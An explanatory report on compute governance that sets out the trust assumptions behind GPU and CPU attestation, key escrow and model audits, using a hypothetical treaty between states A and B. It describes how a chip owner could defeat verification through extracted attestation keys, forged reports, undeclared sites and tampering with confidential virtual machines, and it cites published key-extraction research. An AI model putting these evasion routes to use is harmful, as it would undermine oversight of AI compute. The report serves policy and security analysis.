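# Trust Assumptions in Hardware Attestation and Key Escrow for AI Compute Governance

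## What must a verifier take on trust when it checks how AI chips are used?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the specialised chips that train and run it. Most proposals for it depend on verification, in which one party, the verifier, decides whether to believe a claim that another party, the prover, makes about the chips it runs. Two kinds of tools recur in these proposals. Hardware attestation lets a chip produce signed evidence about itself, and key escrow places cryptographic keys with outside parties. Both tools still require the verifier to trust something, such as a manufacturer's signing key or an official who keeps part of a key in a safe.

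The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons for starting verification with chips. Frontier AI needs them, outsiders can find the buildings that house them, and sellers can withhold them, which is impossible with a published algorithm. One company, TSMC, also makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

### What people want to check

Claims about AI chips mostly concern how much computing took place, where the chips were, and which model they trained or ran.

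The amount of computation matters because laws already use it. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. They learn the model's total from its developer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm a reported figure.

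A chip's location matters because the United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and large-scale smuggling undermines the ban. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* therefore treats location checks as a leading proposal for enforcing export controls. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act, a bill on such checks, into the annual defence package, though it was not yet law. Knowing where a chip is also does little to identify its user, since a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia. A November 2026 rule therefore requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

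Knowing which model ran is the hardest of these and probably the most useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists possible rules, from mandatory safety tests to limits on military models, and observes that most of the work of verifying them is the same. The verifier has to establish which models, data and code the chips processed, and can then run whatever test the rule requires. Counting chips does not establish this, because the same cluster can be used to train a dangerous model or simulate the climate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes that computing power is far more dual-use than fissile material.

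Governments want verification for the same reason they want it in arms control. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from restraint but neither will risk being the only one to show it. Developers have a smaller version of this problem with their competitors. A developer that has followed the rules would also like to prove it without handing its model to the inspector. Chip makers could benefit too, since Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how exported chips are used could replace some country-wide bans, which would let chip makers sell more.

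The owner of the chips has the most opportunity to cheat. An outside hacker must first get into the building or the network, but the owner is already there, installs the firmware, controls the power and cabling, and pays the staff. Ansari calls this a qualitatively different threat from the ones software faces, because the adversary can put the device on a bench, disturb its voltage until a check misfires, or read secrets from its power consumption. Other methods are much cruder. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill accepts "periodic" audits, and an owner who can predict an audit can move incriminating equipment out beforehand. The owner also writes the declaration that the verifier starts from.

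### Attestation, key escrow and trusted setup

In remote attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, which a verifier can check from a distance. The manufacturer gives each chip a private attestation key. On request, the chip measures its software and signs the result with this key. The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the published measurements of approved software. The software often runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor meant to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing code and data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such evidence broadly, covering a component's identity, configuration and operating state. A valid signature shows that something holding the key made the statement, but not that it was an intact chip. Verifying a machine also does not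 establish what it does, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cautions that knowing an AI agent runs on verified hardware is insufficient for governance.

Key escrow means depositing a key, or shares of it, with third parties who may release or use it under stated conditions. A data centre might encrypt the logs of its training runs and leave the decryption key with an escrow agent, so that inspectors could read the logs only after a formal dispute. Because a single agent holding the whole key has a great deal of power, designers often prefer a threshold scheme, which divides the key among n holders so that any t of them can use it but fewer than t cannot. With five holders and a threshold of three, any three can open the logs or, by refusing to take part, keep them closed. Everyone involved has to trust the holders not to do either at the wrong time, and the inspectors also have to trust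 that the deposited key opens the logs.

The idea of a trusted setup comes from cryptography. Some proof systems let a prover show, with a very short proof, that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the inputs. Many of the most compact ones need public parameters that someone generates once, in advance, from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can later forge proofs of false statements that pass the same check as honest proofs. The people who run the setup must therefore destroy the numbers, and nobody can tell from the parameters whether they did. A chip maker's signing key is similar because it is also a secret created before the verifier arrives, and every later check depends on it. Cryptographers have spent years stating precisely what users of a setup must believe, but the equivalent work for chips is much less advanced.

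### Trust assumptions and four questions to ask of them

A trust assumption is a claim that the verifier cannot check within the scheme and that would break one of the scheme's guarantees if it were false. One example is the claim that only genuine chips hold valid attestation keys. If it is false, every signature becomes doubtful, and the verifier cannot detect the problem from the signatures. The claim that a chip loaded the approved firmware is not a trust assumption in an ordinary attestation scheme, because the verifier can check it using the signed measurement.

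A verifier can often check an assumption by adding something from outside the scheme. It can send an inspector to look at the servers, or seal them and point a camera at the seals. It then has to trust the inspector, or the seals and the camera. These new assumptions may be much better ones to rely on, but they are still assumptions. Some assumptions are also hard to check even with outside help. Harack and colleagues point out that once a factory has made a leading-edge chip, nobody can verify its entire structure without destroying it. An inspector can cut open a hundred chips, but has to infer from them what the remaining chips are like.

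For each assumption, it helps to specify exactly who or what the verifier is trusting. "The manufacturer" is usually too broad. The engineers who could have hidden a backdoor in the design and the staff who can use the signing key are different people, and a safeguard against one group may not protect against the other.

Trust assumptions also differ in **which property depends on them**. Integrity means that the evidence is true, confidentiality means that the check reveals nothing beyond its result, and availability means that the chips, keys and checks work when someone needs them. A broken integrity assumption hurts the verifier, who believes something false, while a broken confidentiality assumption usually hurts the prover, whose model or military secrets leak. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that existing confidential computing, the commercial name for TEE-based protection,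 would not protect secrets from every state. Availability matters in designs where a chip halts unless an authority keeps renewing its licence, because the owner has to trust the authority to do so.

A verifier should also ask **whether anyone would notice a failure**. Ansari argues that against states the right standard is tamper evidence, meaning that physical interference, such as drilling into a chip, leaves marks an inspector can find, and cites the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. This standard seems right for enclosures and seals. It helps little with a stolen key, because copying a key leaves the original in place and may leave no trace.

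The last factor is **how many sites fail together**. Ansari thinks that even a state could not afford to open and edit thousands of chips, while a backdoor inserted during design or at the foundry would spread through a whole production run. Ansari gives no cost estimate, but the judgement is plausible. It holds only if the secret inside each chip can be used to impersonate that chip alone. If one chip's secret can be used to impersonate others, a single afternoon of laboratory work may be enough to compromise many chips.

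### A cloud customer, a regulator and a rival state

The same attestation hardware can serve quite different relationships, and the assumptions that are reasonable in one can be absurd in another.

Companies built today's attestation for cloud customers. For example, a bank that rents AI chips wants to know that neither the provider's administrators nor other tenants on the same machine can read its data. The provider is the prover and the bank is the verifier. The provider would lose customers if it were caught cheating, and the chip maker is an outsider with no stake in the bank's secrets, so designers left serious physical attacks out of the threat model. A RAND report that Ansari quotes says the security features of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

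When a regulator checks a domestic firm, the firm owns the confidential data and wants to protect it from the verifier, whereas the bank was both the verifier and the owner of the data. The firm also has a motive to defeat the check, which the cloud provider mostly lacked. But the regulator can legally fine the firm or search its offices, so it does not have to rely on the hardware alone. Ansari expects commercial firms to tamper mostly with firmware and workloads, and believes that signed firmware and secure start-up can in principle deal with this. Ansari rates TEE attestation of workloads as a strong fit for domestic regulation but only "applicable with caveats" between states. Ansari's assessments of its readiness are a little hard to reconcile, since the discussion of domestic rules counts it among tools that are deployable now or soon, while the feasibility table lists it as still requiring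 research.

Rival states have no court to turn to. The prover may have laboratories that can take a chip apart layer by layer, and it may be able to give orders to a chip maker on its own territory. A state that buys its rival's chips also has to worry that they contain hidden switches. Some designs therefore try to avoid trusting either side's chips. Experts disagree about whether any of this can work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

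Diplomacy has not advanced far enough to test these trust assumptions in practice. By mid-November 2026 the United States and China had discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later that month, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and described the mechanisms as varying in maturity. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), if verification cannot give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved means confirm that they stay off.

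### An invented example: states A and B

In this hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A declares 20 data centres, each with 10,000 accelerators (AI chips), all made by one manufacturer. B has to check A's compliance. A encrypts the logs of all 20 sites under a single key and deposits it with five escrow holders, any three of whom can use it together.

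*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-class chips with roughly 10 megawatts and counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A's 200,000 chips are about one per cent of that total. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak. One site of 10,000 chips then performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reaches the limit in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. All 20 sites working on one model would reach it in about two weeks.

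Two weeks is optimistic for A, since training across distant sites loses efficiency. The size of that loss is disputed. Harack and colleagues assume almost none, as a deliberate worst case, while Ansari cites doubts that such methods can keep up with the frontier. Either way, B's time to react depends on how many sites fail together. If B inspects every three months, it has several chances to catch a single cheating site before the run is finished, but it could miss a cheat that works everywhere at once.

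| Trust assumption | Trusted party or object | Property | Would the losing side notice a failure? | Sites that fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the manufacturer can certify a chip as genuine | Staff with access to its signing key | Integrity | Probably not | All 20 |
| Nobody has opened the chips at site 7 | The enclosures, the seals and A's staff | Integrity | Perhaps, at the next inspection | One |
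| No three escrow holders will pool their shares without permission | The five holders | Confidentiality | Probably not | All 20 |
| A has declared every site | A itself | Integrity | Only through satellites, spies or informants | None of the 20; the cheating happens at a 21st |

Every attestation scheme relies on the trust assumption in the last row, because a chip that nobody knows about never receives a request to attest. The assumption is weak. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, the size of one of A's sites. They also report that Epoch AI, a research group, could link only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to a particular company. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would take about 0.2 per cent of the other 4.5 million. Baker and colleagues reason that a prover who wants to avoid detection will choose the route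 least likely to be detected, so better checks by B at the 20 declared sites make an undeclared site more attractive to A.

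## How does an AI server attest to what it is running, and where does trust enter?

At a declared site, B's evidence comes from individual servers. Suppose one has an Intel or AMD processor and eight Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most of the AI computation. A trains its model inside a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment that holds a whole operating system and its programs. Nvidia's recent GPUs have a matching confidential mode, which protects code and data on the GPU and on the link to the processor. The GPU mode works only alongside the processor's, so B needs evidence about both.

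Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, used patents, Nvidia's open-source drivers and experiments on an H100 to piece together how the GPU's side works. Much of the firmware is closed, so parts of their account are inference, and they could only test one GPU at a time.

### Who does what

The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, set out the usual roles in its RATS architecture (RFC 9334). The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. A verifier checks that evidence on behalf of the relying party, which has to act on it. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device, and a reference value provider supplies the reference values for its software. In *ENCLAVEX*'s summary (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), the relying party receives the evidence, forwards it to the verifier and gets back a result, to which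 it can apply its own policy.

RATS uses the word "verifier" more narrowly than arms control does. In RATS, B is the relying party, and the verifier is only the software that does the checking. "Verification service" is a less confusing name for that software.

In A's server, the attester consists of the virtual machine, the processor and the GPUs. Intel or AMD endorses the processor, and Nvidia endorses the GPUs. The chip makers are also the natural source of reference values for their own firmware, but whoever built the virtual machine's software has to supply the reference values for that software. Nvidia also runs a verification service, so B could end up relying on Nvidia to make the GPU, endorse it, provide its reference values and judge the result.

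### Inside the server

The chain of evidence begins in the factory. Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses on each GPU and issues a certificate for it. According to Gu and colleagues, only one small security processor on the chip can read the key. Intel and AMD processors also hold signing keys that their makers vouch for. B has to assume that nobody kept copies of the keys during manufacture, nobody can extract a key later, and the certificates went only to genuine chips.

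When the GPU starts, it runs secure boot, in which each stage checks the signature on the next stage before running it. On some boards a separate Microchip controller comes first, followed by three processors on the GPU itself. The earliest code is in read-only memory, so A cannot tamper with it, but Nvidia cannot repair it. Secure boot blocks firmware that Nvidia did not sign, but it still accepts faulty or malicious firmware that Nvidia signed, so B is also trusting the people who write the firmware and those who control the signing key.

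Secure boot allows only firmware with a valid signature to run, and measured boot records which firmware ran. B needs the record because an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature. The GPU derives its attestation key from its fused secret and hashes of the firmware, then certifies that key with its identity key. Intel's TDX module or AMD's secure processor hashes the virtual machine's software image at launch.

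B then has to assume that the software has not changed since launch. Schambach and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail in an ordinary cloud. An administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and work there with full rights, and the launch measurement stays valid. Their design, EnclaveX, adds a component to the operating system that measures the running application, and it releases decryption keys only to an application that passes. Their concern was a cloud administrator reading a customer's data. In B's case, the administrator works for A and could use the same access to alter the training run.

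To prevent A from replaying an old report, the verification service sends a nonce, a random number used once, and the GPU includes it in its report. If nobody could have predicted the nonce, a valid report with that nonce shows that something holding the key signed it after the request. The report does not show which building the chip is in, or that the chip that responded is the one doing the training.

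The GPU's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration, along with data that identify the driver and firmware versions. The GPU signs all of this with its attestation key. An Intel processor first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, then checks the report and signs a version, called a quote, that outsiders can check. In both cases, if A has extracted an attestation key, it can sign anything with it.

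B also needs to know that the GPU in one report is attached to the virtual machine in the other. During start-up, the GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret through a standard protocol called SPDM. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that the H100 and the driver derive from this secret to protect different kinds of traffic. The processor's signature can then cover the GPU's evidence too, as it does in the system that Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues built (*PAL*M*, 2026).

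The software that checks the GPU usually runs inside the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. A cloud customer controls its virtual machine and can install checking software it trusts, but here the virtual machine belongs to A. Unless B approves the whole software image, including the part that checks the GPU, B has to trust A's check of its own hardware.

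### Checking the report

The verification service first checks the GPU's chain of five certificates, which belong to the attestation key, the device, the authority that provisioned it, the GPU model and Nvidia's root authority. The first two come from the GPU and the others from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the service replaces the driver's version with a copy it already holds. B has to trust that copy and every authority below the root.

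Next, the service checks an Nvidia server to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. This check reveals a compromise only if Nvidia knows about it and is willing to disclose it. It also makes B depend on the server being online, so an outage, whether accidental or ordered by a government, could delay an inspection.

The service then downloads Nvidia's signed lists of reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report. If any measurement differs from the permitted values, the GPU fails the check. A match means that the GPU loaded the firmware Nvidia expected. B still has to trust that the firmware is sound. It has little independent evidence of this, because Nvidia wrote the firmware, designed the processor that measured it and published the reference values.

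If every check succeeds, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the GPU releases the session keys only after attestation succeeds. But Gu and colleagues, who traced the driver, place the key negotiation earlier, during start-up, which seems better supported. The order matters little as long as no secret data reach the GPU before attestation.

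Cloud systems usually hold back other keys as well. The systems described by Schambach and colleagues and in *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) release the keys that decrypt a model or dataset only to software that has passed attestation. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, treats such a consequence for failing attestation as essential and points out that recording results where nobody checks them does nothing for security. If B has no key that A needs, the consequences of a failed check depend on the agreement between A and B.

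### Gaps that remain after a successful check

Gu and colleagues also examined what the server's operator could still see or change with confidential mode on. They scanned about four million fields in the GPU's control registers and found 1,042 that still returned non-zero values. Nvidia has not documented what most of the registers do. On one command channel, the GPU and driver encrypted the commands but left most of the bookkeeping data readable. An attacker might alter those data to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers could not assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because the software is closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

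Attestation has another gap in servers with several GPUs. In Nvidia's B300 systems, the GPUs exchange data through switches, and host software called Fabric Manager sets up the routes. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that a virtual machine could attest its GPUs and see whether the connections were healthy, but could not verify Fabric Manager or the routing tables. B would have to trust A on both, and large training runs depend heavily on these connections.

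The physical security assumption is even harder for B to accept. In C8s, a design for confidential cloud clusters, Asad and colleagues trust the company that houses the machines not to probe the memory bus or swap memory modules. That company often also runs the software that manages the virtual machines, and they treat it as an adversary in that role. They acknowledge that researchers demonstrated physical attacks on current designs in 2024 and 2025. A cloud customer may still accept the assumption, but B would be trusting A not to tamper with A's own servers.

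### Should B run its own verification service?

B can send the evidence to Nvidia's verification service or run the checks itself. If it uses the service, it has to trust Nvidia to apply the right policy to the right evidence. If it runs the checks itself, it can see every comparison, reject firmware that Nvidia still accepts and keep its own records. But it still has to trust Nvidia's root certificate, revocation responses and reference values, which make up most of the inputs to the checks.

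EnclaveX offers a compromise by running its verification service in its own trusted execution environment, which users attest before they rely on the service. A and B could both examine the same code and confirm that the service is running it. But the service depends on the same kind of hardware as the machines it checks.

Trust also depends on whether the endorser is independent of the prover. The Trusted Computing Group notes that collusion is less likely when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, and that cloud operators increasingly make their own chips. If A's data centres belonged to such an operator, the company under inspection would also be vouching for its own hardware.

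A has reason to care about the service's error rate. According to the Trusted Computing Group, one bad attestation signal can wrongly mark hardware worth millions as untrustworthy, and large AI machines have almost no spare capacity, so widespread failures can leave a whole machine idle. A strict policy on failed attestations could cost an honest A a great deal, while a lenient one would give a dishonest A an excuse to dismiss real failures as bugs.

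The table collects the assumptions for one server.

| Trust assumption | Trusted party | Property | Possible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and attestation keys exist only inside genuine chips | Chip makers, including factory and certificate staff | Integrity and confidentiality | One chip's identity appears on two machines |
| Signed firmware does what it should | Firmware authors and those who control the signing key | Integrity and confidentiality | Researchers publish a flaw |
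| The software has not changed since launch | Authors of the software image and A's administrators | Integrity | None in the launch measurements |
| Nobody could predict the nonce | Whoever runs the verification service | Integrity | Repeated values in the service's records |
| The attested GPU belongs to the attested virtual machine | Authors of the checking software | Integrity | None, if A wrote that software |
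| Nobody has physically attacked the server | A | Integrity and confidentiality | Marks or added devices, if an inspector looks |
| The links between GPUs follow the declared routes | A | Integrity and confidentiality | None visible from the virtual machine |
| Revocation answers are complete and current | Chip makers | Integrity and availability | An outage is obvious, but a missing revocation is not |
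| Reference values belong to sound software | Chip makers and the builder of the image | Integrity | An audit finds a flaw |
| The verification service applies the right policy | Nvidia, or B itself | Integrity | A second service reaches a different result |

### What B still does not know

Even if every assumption in the table holds, B knows only that certain genuine chips launched certain software.

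The software could still be harmful, because a hash identifies a program without describing what it does. The Trusted Computing Group considers a hash meaningful only when customers can connect it to something like an audit. One audit can serve every customer who runs the same program, which makes the work affordable. An operator can also publish its software and record each version in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The log makes it hard to hide a malicious version but doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code. If the reference values identify only the version A said it would run, they give B very little assurance.

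The reports may also cover only part of a training run. A site with 10,000 chips has 1,250 eight-GPU servers, and A could submit reports from only 1,000 of them. A could also train for five months on attested servers, then copy the half-finished model elsewhere and continue there. In either case, B would underestimate the total computation even though every report was genuine. The GPU's records describe its firmware and configuration but don't count the operations it has performed. B would need approved software that keeps such a count, and a reliable list of servers to compare it with.

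Attestation cannot supply that list, because it misses undeclared sites and some known chips cannot send a report. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports that many rented GPUs give tenants no access to the vendor's attestation. It proposes a substitute that needs no vendor key. A program times memory accesses across the GPU and uses the pattern to recognise the hardware. This is meant to identify the rented machine and its class, so B would still have to establish separately what the machine was running.

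### From software to claims about models

B ultimately wants to know about a model, such as which data went into it or how it scored on a safety test. Two research prototypes are meant to answer such questions by attesting a program that performs the relevant operation and records its inputs and outputs.

The first is the system that Chantasantitam and colleagues built, which produces what they call property attestations. A property is a statement about how an operation relates its inputs to its outputs. For training, the statement is

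trained model = Train(dataset, settings, architecture, tokenizer)

where the tokenizer is the component that turns text into numbers. The virtual machine loads the inputs, hashes them, carries out the training and hashes the result. It combines the hashes with the name of the operation and a fresh challenge, and the processor signs the whole set along with the measurement of the virtual machine. B can check the signature and compare the hashes with reference values from a trusted authority. It never sees the dataset or the model.

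Large datasets complicate this because they do not fit in protected memory. They stay on a disk that A controls, so A could show one version to the hashing program and another to the training program. The system therefore hashes each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash every time, so the system uses a multiset hash instead:

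MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^m(b)

Here M is the collection of records the program read, h(b) is a number derived from record b, and m(b) is how many times b occurs. The system multiplies the numbers modulo a 2048-bit prime, so the hash is the same whatever order the records come in. This would let A swap records unnoticed, so the system attaches each record's index before hashing. A record served under the wrong index then changes the hash.

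Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system on an Intel processor with one H100. The comparison times below include the overhead of Intel's confidential virtual machine, so the differences reflect only the time that property attestation adds.

| Operation | Without property attestation | With it | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-2, dataset on disk | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
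| Fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, dataset on disk | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
| Test Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU (multiple-choice questions), dataset on disk | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| Run a chat session with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| Attest a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
| Preprocess 1% of a book dataset on disk | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |

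Chantasantitam and colleagues give lower percentages, and put the overhead of common operations below 11 per cent, because they divide the added time by the new total. By their method, the single answer has an overhead of 66 per cent, although it takes three times as long. For long jobs, the overhead is small by either method. Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, which is noticeable when the operation itself is short but negligible in training. Producing the processor's and GPU's signed evidence took about a second.

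The security claims cover less than B would need. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that A controls the host's software and disks, but that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works correctly. They exclude side channels, such as reading secrets from timing, and physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another. They checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for logical flaws in security protocols, treating the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit. The protocol's guarantees held under these assumptions. The model they trained from scratch, GPT-2, has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They suggest that many servers could each prove their part of a training run and combine the hashes, but they leave proofs of distributed training to future work. Until that is done, the method cannot cover the runs that A and B have agreed to limit.

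*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for testing a model when the developer does not want to give it to the auditor and the auditor does not want to reveal its test questions, since the developer could train on them. Both the model and the questions go into a trusted execution environment. The environment creates a new key pair and attests that the public key is its own. The developer and the auditor check this evidence, and each sends its material encrypted. The environment runs the test, releases one overall score and signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. Users can later ask for evidence that the model answering them is the one that received the score.

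This would suit a regulator that wants to confirm a safety test, provided the test itself is good. The regulator would not learn how much computation went into the model, or whether the developer has a more capable model that it never submitted.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and had to use a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, and answered 51.4 per cent of the MMLU questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model. Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU. But by their own prices, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the ordinary processor and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and the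 21.7 figure matches the ordinary processor's cost relative to the GPU's. They expect a version on confidential GPUs to cut the overhead to perhaps five times, but did not build one.

Schnabl and colleagues use a more ambitious threat model than Chantasantitam and colleagues, one that includes attackers with physical access. They argue that memory encryption keeps such attackers out, but the physical attacks that Asad and colleagues cite make this claim hard to accept for the hardware in general use. The protocol also requires everyone to trust Amazon, which supplies the protected hardware and operates the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This would make a false score harder to pass off, but it would put the model and the questions at greater risk, because a break in any one system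 would expose them.

### What confidential computing costs on Blackwell GPUs

A might resist all of this if it slowed training much. In 2026, two groups, at Phala and Confidential.ai, measured the performance loss on Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. Both companies have an interest in confidential computing, but the groups published enough detail to show where the losses come from.

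Confidential mode barely slows computation on the GPU itself. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The delays occur when data or commands cross the encrypted link between the processor and the GPU. Programs that serve models to users normally overlap many small transfers with computation, but in confidential mode those transfers have to queue, which leaves the GPU waiting.

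The size of the loss therefore depends on the software. Yin and Wang used mostly default settings and found losses ranging from 1 per cent, for a lightly loaded service, to 28 per cent. For one model, throughput fell from 4,522 to 3,550 tokens a second, and changing a single scheduling option raised it to 4,104. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

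Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on one B200 server with confidential mode on and off. Sending each piece of work to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One program sent work about 185 times per step of text generation, which added more than 2 milliseconds to each step. A standard single-GPU setup lost 34 to 39 per cent of its throughput, but well-configured systems lost only 1 to 3 per cent. Older hardware with less tuning can do much worse, and on an H200, Schambach and colleagues found gaps of 35 to 63 per cent between confidential and ordinary operation, with the smallest gap at the largest batch size.

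Training matters more for the limit that A and B agreed. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 per cent on eight GPUs and attributed all of it to encrypting traffic between the GPUs. At a site with 10,000 chips, that is equivalent to losing 1,000 to 1,300. The loss there could be higher, because a large training run spans more than a thousand servers and neither group measured traffic between servers.

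## What is lost when an attestation key leaks, and can trust be restored?

Someone with a copy of a chip's attestation key could send a verifier a validly signed report that a machine is running approved software when it is training a forbidden model or is switched off.

Reports that B received before the leak are still good evidence. B knows when each one arrived, so nobody could have forged it later. But B rarely knows when a leak happened, so it usually has to doubt every report received after the last date on which the key was certainly safe, which may be the day the chip left the factory. An outsider who sees an old report for the first time can't even trust its date, because whoever holds the key can write a report today and date it last year. B could prevent this by entering each report in a transparency log as it arrives.

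### How much depends on each key

A's 200,000 accelerators fill 25,000 servers, with eight in each. A leaked key can affect anywhere from one chip to all 200,000.

| Leaked key | Past reports B can no longer rely on | Future reports B can no longer rely on | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU's attestation key | That GPU's, since the leak | That GPU's, until it has a new key | 1 |
| One processor's attestation key | That server's, since the leak | That server's, until it has a new key | 8 |
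| A key shared by a product generation | The whole generation's, since the leak | The whole generation's, until every chip has a new key | All 200,000, if A bought one generation |
| The manufacturer's firmware signing key | Those of any chip that may have run forged firmware since the leak | The same, until the chips reject the old signing key | Up to 200,000 |
| The manufacturer's root key | Those received since the leak from chips B had not already recorded | The same, until there is a new root | All 200,000, unless B recorded them earlier |

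A leaked processor key affects eight GPUs because the processor attests to the virtual machine that checks them. A thief with a device key can impersonate only that device, since the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to one identity. B has to check that identity, though, because a verification service that checked only whether the certificate was genuine would accept the same stolen key for all 25,000 servers.

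Giving each chip its own secret avoids the danger of a shared key, but a design flaw in a chip generation can bring much of that danger back. If the flaw lets an owner extract the secret from any chip of that generation, the owner still has to repeat the extraction on each chip, but the verifier has to doubt all of them.

With the firmware signing key, A could sign its own firmware, and secure boot would accept it. Measured boot might still expose the forgery, because the firmware's hash would not match the reference values. That protection fails if the forged firmware runs early enough to control the measurements or reach the attestation key.

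A flaw in AMD's server processors shows what losing a signing key might look like. The processors did not properly check signatures on microcode, the low-level code inside a processor, and AMD acknowledged that an attacker with administrator rights could exploit this. Several generations had the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025). AMD learned of it on 25 September 2024 and fixed it on 17 December, but it was not made public until 3 February 2025, so a verifier in B's position would have had no public warning for 131 days.

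Whoever holds the root key can issue certificates for nonexistent chips and have them attest to anything. The genuine chips still work, but B can identify them only if it recorded their identity certificates before the leak. The root holder could also tamper with the reference data. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* includes a separate certificate for signing data about firmware versions, and a forged version of that certificate could make outdated firmware look current.

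A manufacturer that keeps copies of its chips' secrets could cause similar damage without losing its root key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by a developer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep root key material for every processor. It adds that a government could order them to hand it over, but acknowledges that this is speculative. Intel's documentation suggests that Intel may either store a server's root keys or discard them after deriving the attestation key, depending on how the owner registers the server. B can read a flag in the certificate that records which option applies, but cannot check that Intel deleted the keys.

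### Researchers have already obtained keys

The assumption that attestation keys stay inside genuine chips has failed on hardware in general use. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes taking attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with equipment that cost less than $1,000, a result made public in October 2025. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reported in May 2026 that software alone could extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines, and that an attacker could then forge reports for any firmware version.

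The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who copies a key has good reason to hide it.

In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD described the weakness on which Shen and Qin's work depends as a legacy issue that it had mitigated in 2021, and told them for much the same reason that their finding required no further action. The newer firmware protects an honest owner who installs it. It does not help B, because B relies on the attestation report to learn which firmware a machine runs, and a dishonest owner can now forge that report.

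### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

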